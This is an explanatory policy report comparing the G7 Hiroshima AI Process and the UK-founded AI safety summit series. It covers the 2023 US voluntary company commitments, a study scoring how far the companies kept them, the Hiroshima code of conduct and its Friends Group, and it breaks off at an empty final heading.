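# How governments consult each other on AI oversight: the G7 Hiroshima process and the UK-founded summit series compared

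## What the two frameworks are, and what would count as convergence

Since 2023, governments have consulted one another on the oversight of advanced artificial intelligence in two main ways. Consultation here means that governments discuss a proposed rule or pledge, before or after adopting it, without any duty to agree. The first is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the Group of Seven (G7) began under Japan's presidency and which led to a code of conduct for companies. The second is a series of summits that the United Kingdom opened at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with China among the participants. Later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Both grew out of concern about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and neither has produced a binding rule.

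### Why governments want shared oversight

An AI model trained in California can be on sale in Nairobi or Lyon the day it comes out, though the authorities there had no part in deciding whether it was safe. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compares and coordinates their policies, writes in *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* that "AI knows no borders". Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it run, anyone can copy them and no government can recall them.

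The developers are concentrated in a few places. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 June 2023, the UK government ranked Britain third in AI behind the United States and China, and named OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as the three most advanced frontier laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google. If the country in third place depends this heavily on American firms, countries further down the table have even less bargaining power. For most governments, shared oversight is a way to gain some influence over products they will import anyway.

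*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that operate across borders, reports an argument by Perboli, Simionato and Pratali that two risks follow when jurisdictions fail to coordinate. One is regulatory arbitrage, where firms shift their work to wherever the rules are lightest. The other is fragmentation of norms, where a company has to prove much the same thing to several regulators in several formats. These predictions help explain why governments began consulting each other, but they don't measure any harm.

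Governments also want to host AI companies, which discourages convergence, because a government that advertises its own rules to investors has a reason to keep them different from its neighbours'. In the June 2023 announcement Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said, "No one country can do this alone." But in the same document his government said that leaving the European Union let Britain act "more quickly and agilely", and welcomed the American firm Palantir's decision to put its European AI headquarters in the UK.

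### The institutions, and how two routes opened in 2023

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty and no permanent staff. The presidency passes to another member each year, and the country holding it sets much of the agenda. The G7 can therefore start initiatives quickly but is badly placed to sustain them, so it often hands long-term work to the OECD.

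The OECD's council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019, and the organisation describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Five recommendations for national policy follow. The language is broad. On safety, for example, AI systems should pose no "unreasonable" risks and, since a revision in May 2024, people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that threatens undue harm. The OECD lists 47 adherents. The G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the same text in June 2019, so countries across the main geopolitical divide had agreed on general wording before the Hiroshima process and the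 summit series began in 2023.

The Global Partnership on AI began in June 2020 with fifteen founding members, as a place for governments and experts to run practical projects. It partnered with the OECD in July 2024. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, it now has 46 member countries plus the European Union. The members include India but not China. New members must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, pay 20,000 euros a year and get the consent of every existing member.

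These bodies already existed when ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, pushed AI up the diplomatic agenda. The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima on 19–21 May 2023. In their communiqué, which Japan's Cabinet Office excerpts in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), they conceded that the governance of new digital technologies had "not necessarily kept pace". They told their ministers to set up a Hiroshima AI process with the OECD and the Global Partnership, for discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. They suggested governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics.

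Britain announced its summit seventeen days after the G7's Hiroshima meeting closed. The week before the announcement, dozens of experts had warned that AI might endanger humanity on the scale of pandemics or nuclear weapons. Britain planned to agree measures at the summit to "evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI". Its initial focus was catastrophe, while the G7 process had started with copyright and disinformation, but Britain belonged to both and promised to build on the G7's work. That summer, the United States also consulted twenty governments on pledges from its own companies. The G7 (2023) leaders issued their statement on the Hiroshima process on 30 October, alongside the eleven-action Hiroshima code. The Bletchley Park summit, which the UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* had set for 1 and 2 November, opened two days later.

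### From declaration to statute

Nearly everything the two processes have produced is soft law, meaning written norms, such as declarations and codes, that guide conduct but are not legally binding. These forms are easy to confuse because they are often worded similarly.

| Form | Who makes it | What follows if someone ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments | Political embarrassment | Bletchley Declaration |
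| Code of conduct | Governments or an organisation, for companies to apply | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to the code | Hiroshima code |
| Company pledge | Companies, often at a government's request | Bad publicity; no regulator can enforce the pledge as such | Company commitments at Seoul |
| Treaty | Governments, which then ratify it | A breach of international law towards the other parties | Council of Europe convention on AI |
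| Statute | A legislature | Fines, orders or court action, if the statute provides for them | EU AI Act |

Lawyers look at a text's verbs to judge whether it is meant to be binding. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in a text they do not want to be binding, and to write "should" or "intend to" instead. It also recommends avoiding "will", which can leave the parties' intention unclear. The OECD principles fit this pattern, using "should" for both AI actors and AI systems. The OECD adds that its Recommendations are not legally binding but carry an expectation that adherents "will do their best". Non-binding texts can therefore have political weight, and governments argue over them line by line.

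Soft law lets governments act faster. The UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* explains that British ministers must lay a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and that the Commons can delay ratification indefinitely. Ministers need not notify Parliament of a non-binding instrument. The drawback is that a later minister can also abandon such an instrument without asking the legislature.

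The treaty route is slow by comparison. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first binding international treaty of its kind. It had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Signing signals an intention, but signatories accept the obligations only when they ratify. The treaty register in the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed a single ratification in October 2026, by the European Union, and no date of entry into force. The convention also lets its parties choose how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will cover them through its AI Act, Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations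 to them, and Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures".

Statutes have the most force, but they don't always take full effect at once. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a statute can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules, while voluntary guidance may describe a practice in far more detail but carry no penalty. Comparing countries by their best-known documents is therefore a poor method.

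### Three kinds of convergence, and a test for each

Convergence means that governments or companies grow more alike in the words they endorse, what they do, or the laws they pass. Convergence in one of these is weak evidence of convergence in the others.

Two governments converge in wording if they have endorsed the same operative sentence or adopted the same definition. The OECD's definition of an AI system meets this test. It roughly covers a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The OECD reports that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use it in their rules or guidance. This helps officials in Brussels and Washington at least be sure they are discussing the same thing.

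The test for convergence in practice is narrower. In the past year, a public body in each country must have carried out pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release, on at least one frontier model. A country also passes if it formally accepts another's results in place of its own. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists such mutual recognition among the aims of the international network formed in 2024 by many AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. For companies, the test is whether they do the same checks under the same code. Some evidence comes from the reporting framework, an OECD-run questionnaire on the Hiroshima code. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that the first answers from nineteen companies appeared in April 2025.

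The test for legal convergence is whether the same act by a developer, such as releasing a model without reporting a serious risk it knows about, would break an enforceable duty in both of two countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) suggests that it often would not. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions impose no reporting duty of their own, including three G7 members (Canada, France and Germany). But EU law does impose one in France and Germany, so the test has to count any duty that applies to the developer, whoever wrote it. Overall, the study found convergence in the form of governance and in the institutions that carry it out, but little in binding duties on model developers.

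The G7 asked for interoperability, meaning rules that differ but fit together well enough for work done under one to count under another. Its leaders wrote in May 2023 that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", and *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, stresses that the leaders did not try to harmonise these instruments. The Hiroshima code likewise leaves each jurisdiction to decide how to implement its actions, as *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. Mutual recognition therefore passes the practice test, but interoperability still requires relevant practices on both sides. If one country tests models and the other does not, they have no results to exchange.

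Suppose two invented countries, Arvania and Belland, sign a declaration containing this sentence: "Developers should test their most capable models for serious risks before release." Arvania hires forty specialists, gets access to a new model six weeks before launch, finds that it gives usable help with a cyberattack, and persuades the developer to delay release by a month. Belland puts the sentence on a ministry website, and its main developer runs some tests of its own and publishes a paragraph about them. Both governments can truthfully report that they have honoured the declaration, because the sentence doesn't specify who checks the tests or what happens after a bad result. The two countries pass the test for convergence in words but not the one for practice. They also fail the legal test, because neither has a law on the subject and a shared absence of law does not count.

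Suppose Arvania then holds an election and the new minister closes the testing team. She doesn't have to repeal anything to do this, and the declaration still stands. The two countries' conduct has become more alike, because neither government now tests anything. This kind of convergence doesn't improve oversight, so the practice test requires an act by a public body as well as resemblance.

Arvania's election also shows why "lasting" agreement has to mean agreement that survives a change of government in a leading member, that is, a country that founded one of the routes or hosts frontier developers. To count as surviving, the new government has to reaffirm the text, continue the practice or leave the law in force. Merely not revoking an old text is not enough. This is a demanding test, but it already applies to Britain, which changed its governing party in July 2024, and the United States,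 which did so in January 2025. China has had no comparable change, so its commitments have not faced this test. The next summit is due in Geneva, on dates that the Swiss Federal Office of Communications published in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

### Timeline

- 19–21 May 2023: G7 summit, Hiroshima
- 7 June 2023: British summit announcement
- July 2023: US company pledges
- 7 September 2023: G7 digital ministers' statement
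- 30 October 2023: Hiroshima principles and code
- 1–2 November 2023: Bletchley Park summit
- 1 December 2023: G7 ministers' statement on the Hiroshima policy framework
- May 2024: Seoul summit
- 7 February 2025: Hiroshima reporting framework
- February 2025: Paris summit
- April 2025: first company reports
- February 2026: New Delhi summit
- 21–22 June 2027: Geneva summit (planned)

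## The United States consults twenty governments on company pledges, July 2023

On 21 July 2023, two months after the G7 met in Hiroshima and six weeks after Britain announced its summit, President Biden hosted representatives of seven AI companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The White House said it had consulted twenty other governments on these commitments, which it presented as support for the G7 process and the British summit.

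### The eight commitments

The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), groups the commitments under three headings.

| Heading | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Test models internally and with outside experts |
| Safety | 2. Work toward sharing information on risks with one another and with governments |
| Security | 3. Protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and insiders |
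| Security | 4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws |
| Trust | 5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks |
| Trust | 6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them |
| Trust | 7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy |
| Trust | 8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change |

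The promises on testing and information sharing matter most to other governments, because they could produce evidence about a model that a foreign regulator cannot get any other way. The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. They would draw on "independent domain experts" and pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as discrimination. But each company chooses its own experts. No government, American or foreign, gained a right to test anything, and a bad result does not oblige a company to hold a model back. O'Brien and Miller's Associated Press report, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted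 that the pledges gave no detail about the outside oversight.

The wording on information sharing is softer still. The companies would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on safety risks, "dangerous or emergent capabilities" and "attempts to circumvent safeguards". Their firm promise was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing common standards, and they would engage with governments, "including the U.S. government", only "as appropriate". The White House used stronger wording in its press fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces in full. There the companies "commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments", without the "work toward". An official in Nairobi or Seoul who read only the fact sheet would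 have thought the companies had made a firmer promise than they had.

The pledges were also narrow in scope. Commitments that referred to particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. So the pledges on testing and reporting covered no model then on sale, and a company behind the leaders could have released a model as good as GPT-4 without the pledges applying to it.

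The companies intended the pledges to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the text does not specify whose regulations. The White House called the pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step was valuable but had to lead to binding rules.

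### The twenty governments

In the July fact sheet the White House wrote that it had "already consulted on the voluntary commitments" with twenty countries. Six were America's partners in the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. The other fourteen were:

- in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, India, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- in Latin America, Brazil, Chile and Mexico
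- in the Middle East, Israel and the United Arab Emirates
- in Africa, Kenya and Nigeria
- in Europe, the Netherlands

The twenty governments include neither China, which attended the Bletchley Park summit that autumn, nor the European Union as an institution, whose AI Act was already well advanced in July.

The White House wrote that the United States wanted the pledges to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process, Britain's hosting of its summit and India's chairing of the Global Partnership on AI. All three countries were among the twenty consulted. The White House described the Hiroshima process as "a critical forum for developing shared principles". A week later, in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, Secretary of State Blinken and Commerce Secretary Raimondo promised to design AI governance with developing countries and gave India a "critical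 role" in that work.

### What is public about the consultation

The word "already" means the consultation took place before 21 July. The FedScoop news report *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* drew on an official's briefing the day before the announcement and named Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries consulted. The consultation's starting date is unknown. In May, Biden and Vice President Harris had met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. If the pledges grew out of that meeting, officials had less than three months to draft them, agree on them with seven companies and consult twenty governments.

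The White House did not disclose whether it sent the twenty governments a draft, held meetings or made telephone calls, or which ministries it spoke to. A client note from the law firm Lewis Brisbois, *White House Announces Voluntary Commitments Of Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), reported that the White House was encouraged by its discussions with allies. That suggests some exchange, but the note gave no details.

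The White House didn't publish an earlier draft with the pledges either, so outsiders cannot tell from its documents whether any government's comments changed the text. The text did change later, when eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI British, so two of the consulted governments now had a domestic company making pledges to Washington. The new version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies the pledges to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model to date. This was an improvement, because a company well behind the leaders could have signed the July text and never released a model that it covered, whereas the September text would cover its next more powerful model. An allied government may have asked for this change, but a simpler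 explanation is that most of the new signatories were not at the frontier, and the July wording would have committed them to almost nothing.

The White House also changed its account of the consultation. In July it said it had consulted the twenty governments "on" the commitments. In its September fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), it said it had consulted the same twenty "in developing these commitments". It also went from saying that the pledges were intended to complement the Japanese, British and Indian efforts to saying that they did. The September wording implies that the twenty governments helped shape the text, but the White House gave no example of anything they had contributed.

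### Consulted or informed?

The main advantage of starting with one country was speed. The United States had signatures by July, while the G7 ministers had until the end of the year for their discussions. It also had the right signatories, since all seven companies were American and between them ran the three laboratories that Britain had named as the most advanced. A pledge to Tokyo or Ottawa would have had to come from much the same companies. Blinken and Raimondo argued that the United States had the "ability and responsibility to lead" because it was home to many of the leading firms.

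However, the allies may simply have been hearing about a finished deal. Blinken and Raimondo described the next step as working through the G7 to "expand and internationalise these commitments", which places the partners' contribution after the American text. Similarly, Nick Clegg of Meta told FedScoop that the pledges "create a model for other governments to follow", and Brad Smith of Microsoft hoped to see them included in talks on an international code of conduct. The text also contains nothing that looks like a concession to a foreign government, such as access to test results or a named contact for serious incidents.

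The allies may still have had a say. Governments usually keep such exchanges private, and a government that consults others need not change anything in response. If a ministry in Singapore read a draft and had no objections, it was consulted, even though the final text doesn't show it. An earlier draft, or an account from one of the twenty governments, would show whether they influenced the text. Without either, it is safer to conclude that the United States spoke to these governments before the announcement than that they helped write the pledges.

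The July consultation, and whether the United States took the responses into account, mattered more to the fourteen governments outside the G7 than to the six G7 partners. The six could also negotiate over the Hiroshima code, which the G7 published three months later.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

The White House created no mechanism to check compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored the compliance of all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024.

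The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got one point for an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the wording required, and zero otherwise. The team counted only material available by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vagueness of the pledges, which made it hard to decide, for example, what counts as "advancing privacy".

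The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. The researchers suspect the pledges fitted the first group's business better, since both groups had at least fifteen months to publish something.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The higher figure is inconsistent with the paper's other numbers. If eleven companies scored zero and none of the remaining five scored above 66.7%, the average cannot exceed 20.8%. The second-lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero on it.

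The results on information sharing are the most relevant to consultation between governments. All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with a government, which they earned through agreements that gave the same institute access to their models. They were also the only two to show they had red-teamed for every risk on the White House's list.

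These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company may score zero because it did the work without disclosing it, which is a reasonable choice for some security measures. A high score can also reflect little work. The highest average, 92.2% for watermarking and related methods, comes largely from companies that scored full marks because they make no audio or image models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

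The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledges. Partly to answer that question, the researchers recommend that signatories of future pledges report after six months on what they did for each pledge.

### After the change of administration

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) explained that the order had required leading developers to share safety test results with the federal government. The pledges were the companies' own promises, so rescinding the order did not cancel them. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, left open whether the companies would keep honouring their pledges.

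The companies had been cautious about this even before the inauguration. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen whether they would stick to the pledges for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements that did not answer the question, and the article carried no reply from the other seven.

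Anthropic then removed the pledges from its website without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, which cited the watchdog The Midas Project. Jack Clark, a co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). By 28 August 2025 the pledges were back, listed fourth of eight sets of voluntary commitments on Anthropic's transparency page. But the page's descriptions of the company's actual practices refer mostly to the Hiroshima code and the promises companies made at Seoul in 2024.

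The January 2025 repeal did not reaffirm the pledges, but Anthropic continued one practice they had encouraged. In August 2025 it was still giving its models to the American testing institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and to the institute's British counterpart.

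## The G7 Hiroshima AI Process: principles, code of conduct and supporters

Three months after the White House announced pledges from AI companies, the G7 published a code of conduct that covers many of the same topics. The Hiroshima code lists eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, from testing a model before release to protecting personal data. The G7 negotiated it in just over five months, although its members disagreed about whether to regulate AI by law. By August 2026, 69 countries and the European Union belonged to a group that supports the process, but membership does not oblige them to do anything.

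### From the Hiroshima summit to the leaders' endorsement

In May 2023 the G7 leaders told their ministers to run the process "through a G7 working group". Japan, which held the G7 presidency, supplied the group's chair, Yoichi Iida of its communications ministry. His June 2024 slide deck, *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024), also lists him as chair of the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, so by then, if not earlier, he led both the G7 group and the OECD committee closest to its subject.

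The OECD's main contribution was a questionnaire survey of the G7 members. It published the results in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a report its secretariat compiled in July and August. According to the G7 ministers, the members' main shared concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and security. The ministers presented the principles and the code as their own work, and later credited the report as "input to discussions" on them.

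The talks started slowly. On 12 July, *International rules for AI* (2023), by the news service Table.Media, reported that agreement was "still difficult". Japan had asked the other members to say by that day what kind of framework they wanted to adopt together. According to Table.Media's information from Brussels, the White House had decided that everything was going too slowly and was making its own push. On 21 July, Biden announced the company pledges.

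Members differed most over binding rules. The EU was negotiating its AI Act, and Canada had a bill on "high-impact" systems before parliament. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom as preferring lighter, sector-by-sector rules. An explainer in the Indian newspaper The Hindu called the task "really challenging" because of such differences. In October 2023, the Brussels think tank CERRE (2023) used a European Commission survey on the process to recommend that the other G7 countries adapt the AI Act's risk-based approach to generative AI. The final code includes the phrase "risk-based approach" but not the Act's risk categories, which each carry different duties.

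On 7 September the ministers published ten draft principles and promised a code based on them. Table.Media's *G7 ministers agree on guidelines for generative AI* (2023) reports that by 12 October they had a draft of the guidelines, which Japan had not released but the French news service Contexte had obtained. The final October text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, is firmer than the September draft in some places and looser in others. The G7 deleted the words "endeavor to" from the passage on finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, added incident reporting, and called on developers to implement their risk policies as well as disclose them. But it qualified watermarking with "where technically feasible" and the adoption of technical standards with "where appropriate". It also added an eleventh action, on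 data and intellectual property. In its statements, the G7 does not attribute any of these changes to a particular government.

The American pledges clearly influenced the code. All eight have a counterpart among its eleven actions, and some phrases are nearly identical. In July the companies had promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for common standards, and under the code developers should "establish or join mechanisms" for the same purpose. Inflection AI, one of the seven original signatories, supported the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* because it built on the White House commitments and made them operate "not just in the US but globally". Blinken and Raimondo had proposed this global extension in July.

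But three of the actions in the G7 code, on risk-management policies, international technical standards and data, have no matching pledge. The code also covers "the most advanced AI systems" in general, while the July pledges apply only to future, more powerful models.

On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed the principles and the code, and called on developers to commit to applying the code. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted that Biden issued his executive order on AI the same day. The principles and the code have the same eleven headings. The principles contain little else, while the code adds several paragraphs of guidance under most of them.

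On 1 December the G7 ministers combined these texts with the OECD report and some joint projects in a "Comprehensive Policy Framework". They extended the principles to everyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth principle on digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. They also planned a public list of organisations that commit to the code.

### What developers should do under the code

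The G7 describes the code as "voluntary guidance". The table groups the eleven actions by subject and includes quotes that show how firmly each group is worded.

| Subject | Actions | What developers should do | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and risk reduction | 1, 5 | Test models, reduce the risks they find and publish their risk policies | They "commit to devote attention" to listed risks "as appropriate" |
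| Monitoring after release | 2 | Watch for flaws, incidents and misuse | They are "encouraged to consider" ways for outsiders to report flaws, such as bounties |
| Public reporting and information sharing | 3, 4 | Report on each significant new release; share risk information with other developers and governments | Reports "should include" test results; sharing is "as appropriate" |
| Security | 6 | Protect model weights, servers and data from hackers and insiders | "a commitment to have in place a vulnerability management process" |
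| Content provenance | 7 | Help users recognise AI-generated content | "where technically feasible" |
| Research and global problems | 8, 9 | Fund safety research; build AI for climate, health and education | They "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" |
| Standards | 10 | Help write and use international technical standards | They are "encouraged to contribute" |
| Data | 11 | Manage data quality; protect personal data and copyright | They are "encouraged to implement appropriate safeguards" |

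"Commit" is an odd verb in a code that governments wrote for companies. It can only describe companies that have endorsed the code, and no regulator can enforce even their commitments. The code uses "must" only once, to say that states must respect their existing obligations under human rights law.

The firmest verbs often appear in promises that are hard to check. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company has devoted attention to a risk "as appropriate", or how much research would be enough. The verb is only "encouraged" for copyright, where a real safeguard could leave a developer with much less training data. The main exceptions are security and public reporting. A company either has a process for managing vulnerabilities or it doesn't, and anyone can see whether it has published a report on its latest model.

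Action 1 is the most detailed. Developers should use both internal and "independent external" testing, at several points in a model's life and particularly before release. They should keep records of data sets and decisions so that others can trace how they built the system. The list of risks covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, and threats to democratic values. The last risk listed is an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The American pledges had covered most of these risks, but not nuclear weapons, threats to democratic values or the chain reaction.

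The code asks developers to carry out "appropriate mitigation" after a bad test result, but it does not define a result bad enough to stop a release. Under its preamble, organisations "should not develop or deploy" systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. This is close to a prohibition, but the G7 did not define "substantial". The report on a new model should include the red-teaming results that the company used to judge whether the model was fit to leave development. The public should therefore learn how the company reached its decision, but no government takes part in that decision. Action 4 lists public authorities as recipients of information, "as appropriate".

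### Why each jurisdiction may go its own way

The preamble allows jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions, which did much to make agreement possible. The ministers' September draft had been more explicit, allowing for "legal frameworks", "voluntary commitments", other instruments or a combination of these.

This clause let every member endorse the code without changing its policy. The EU could carry on with a statute and fines, and the United States could point to pledges it already had. For example, the clause allows one government to require the reports on new models in action 3 by law, another to recommend them in a guideline, and a third to leave them to the companies. Without it, either the EU would have had to accept that voluntary promises were enough, or the United States and Japan would have had to promise legislation, and neither was likely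 by the end of 2023.

The members therefore set aside their disagreement over binding rules. The leaders had already accepted such differences in May, as the EU moved closer to adopting its AI Act, according to the Reuters report in Ukrinform's *G7 calls to adopt international technical standards for artificial intelligence*. The code's preamble also presents it as something for developers to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Governments could regard the code as either a stopgap or sufficient on its own, depending on whether they wanted a law.

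The clause that lets governments choose how to implement the code also makes it hard for them to breach it. If every way of implementing it is acceptable, and the G7 set no deadline, a member that does nothing is difficult to tell apart from one that is still choosing its approach. The clause protects developers much less, because a company that endorses the code takes on the same eleven actions wherever it is based.

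### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

Japan wanted support from beyond the G7, but reopening the text to dozens of governments could have undone the agreement. It therefore created a separate group that countries could join without renegotiating the text. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD ministerial meeting on 2 May 2024. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. The G7 countries also belong to it.

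| Date | Countries and regions | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | None yet |
| February 2025 | Not given | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August 2026 (partners: October) | 70 | 52 |

The latest figures come from ministry lists reported on a Japanese news site in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The 70 are 69 countries and the EU. Much of the recent growth has come from outside the rich world. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt joined between February and October 2025, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2025).

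The second column of figures refers to the Partners' Community, which Japan launched at the Friends Group's first in-person meeting, in Tokyo in February 2025. It lets companies, international organisations and campaign groups support the Friends Group's work. Its members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, the World Bank and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

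Friends Group members endorse "the spirit of the process", according to *AI Diplomacy*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This is a weaker commitment than endorsing the code, and it doesn't mean members agree on wording, because a country can support the spirit of a text without accepting any particular sentence in it. Accounts of the group often miss this distinction. In June 2024, Gulf Today's *G7 agrees to launch action plan over AI impact on labour* described more than fifty countries and regions as having "signed onto the framework". The ministry goes further and claims that "implementation" of the guidelines and code is expanding to the Global South, which the membership figures alone can't support.

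Unlike the Global Partnership on AI, the Friends Group doesn't appear to charge an annual fee. Members don't have to pass a law, test a model or persuade their companies to report. They can attend meetings, exchange information and volunteer for projects.

The Friends Group set out its projects in an Action Plan at its second in-person meeting, in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. Members would work on the plan "on a voluntary basis" (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Only four governments among the group's 66 countries and regions lead a project: Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt. Thailand plans to host a workshop with the OECD, Britain and Japan, where Southeast Asian officials will test a prototype OECD policy toolkit. The UN Development Programme plans to help more than twenty countries prepare for AI, and SaferAI, a European nonprofit, plans to hold a workshop on modelling large-scale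 risks from frontier AI.

In the project that could do most for convergence, Singapore and Japan will compare the Hiroshima code, action by action, with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), so that a company following one can see what more it must do to follow the other. Under the same plan, the two countries and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea lead a wider study of interoperability. The school will compare the Hiroshima reporting questions with rules in education.

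Other entries in the plan describe work that would have happened anyway. Anthropic's entry covers a website and an economic index that the company already maintains, and the entry from KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, describes an information site that it "has already established". The group can spread knowledge of the code at little cost, which is useful to a ministry starting from nothing. However, the plan sets no targets for how many countries should apply the code or how many companies should follow it.

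### Is the code too vague, and did too few countries write it?

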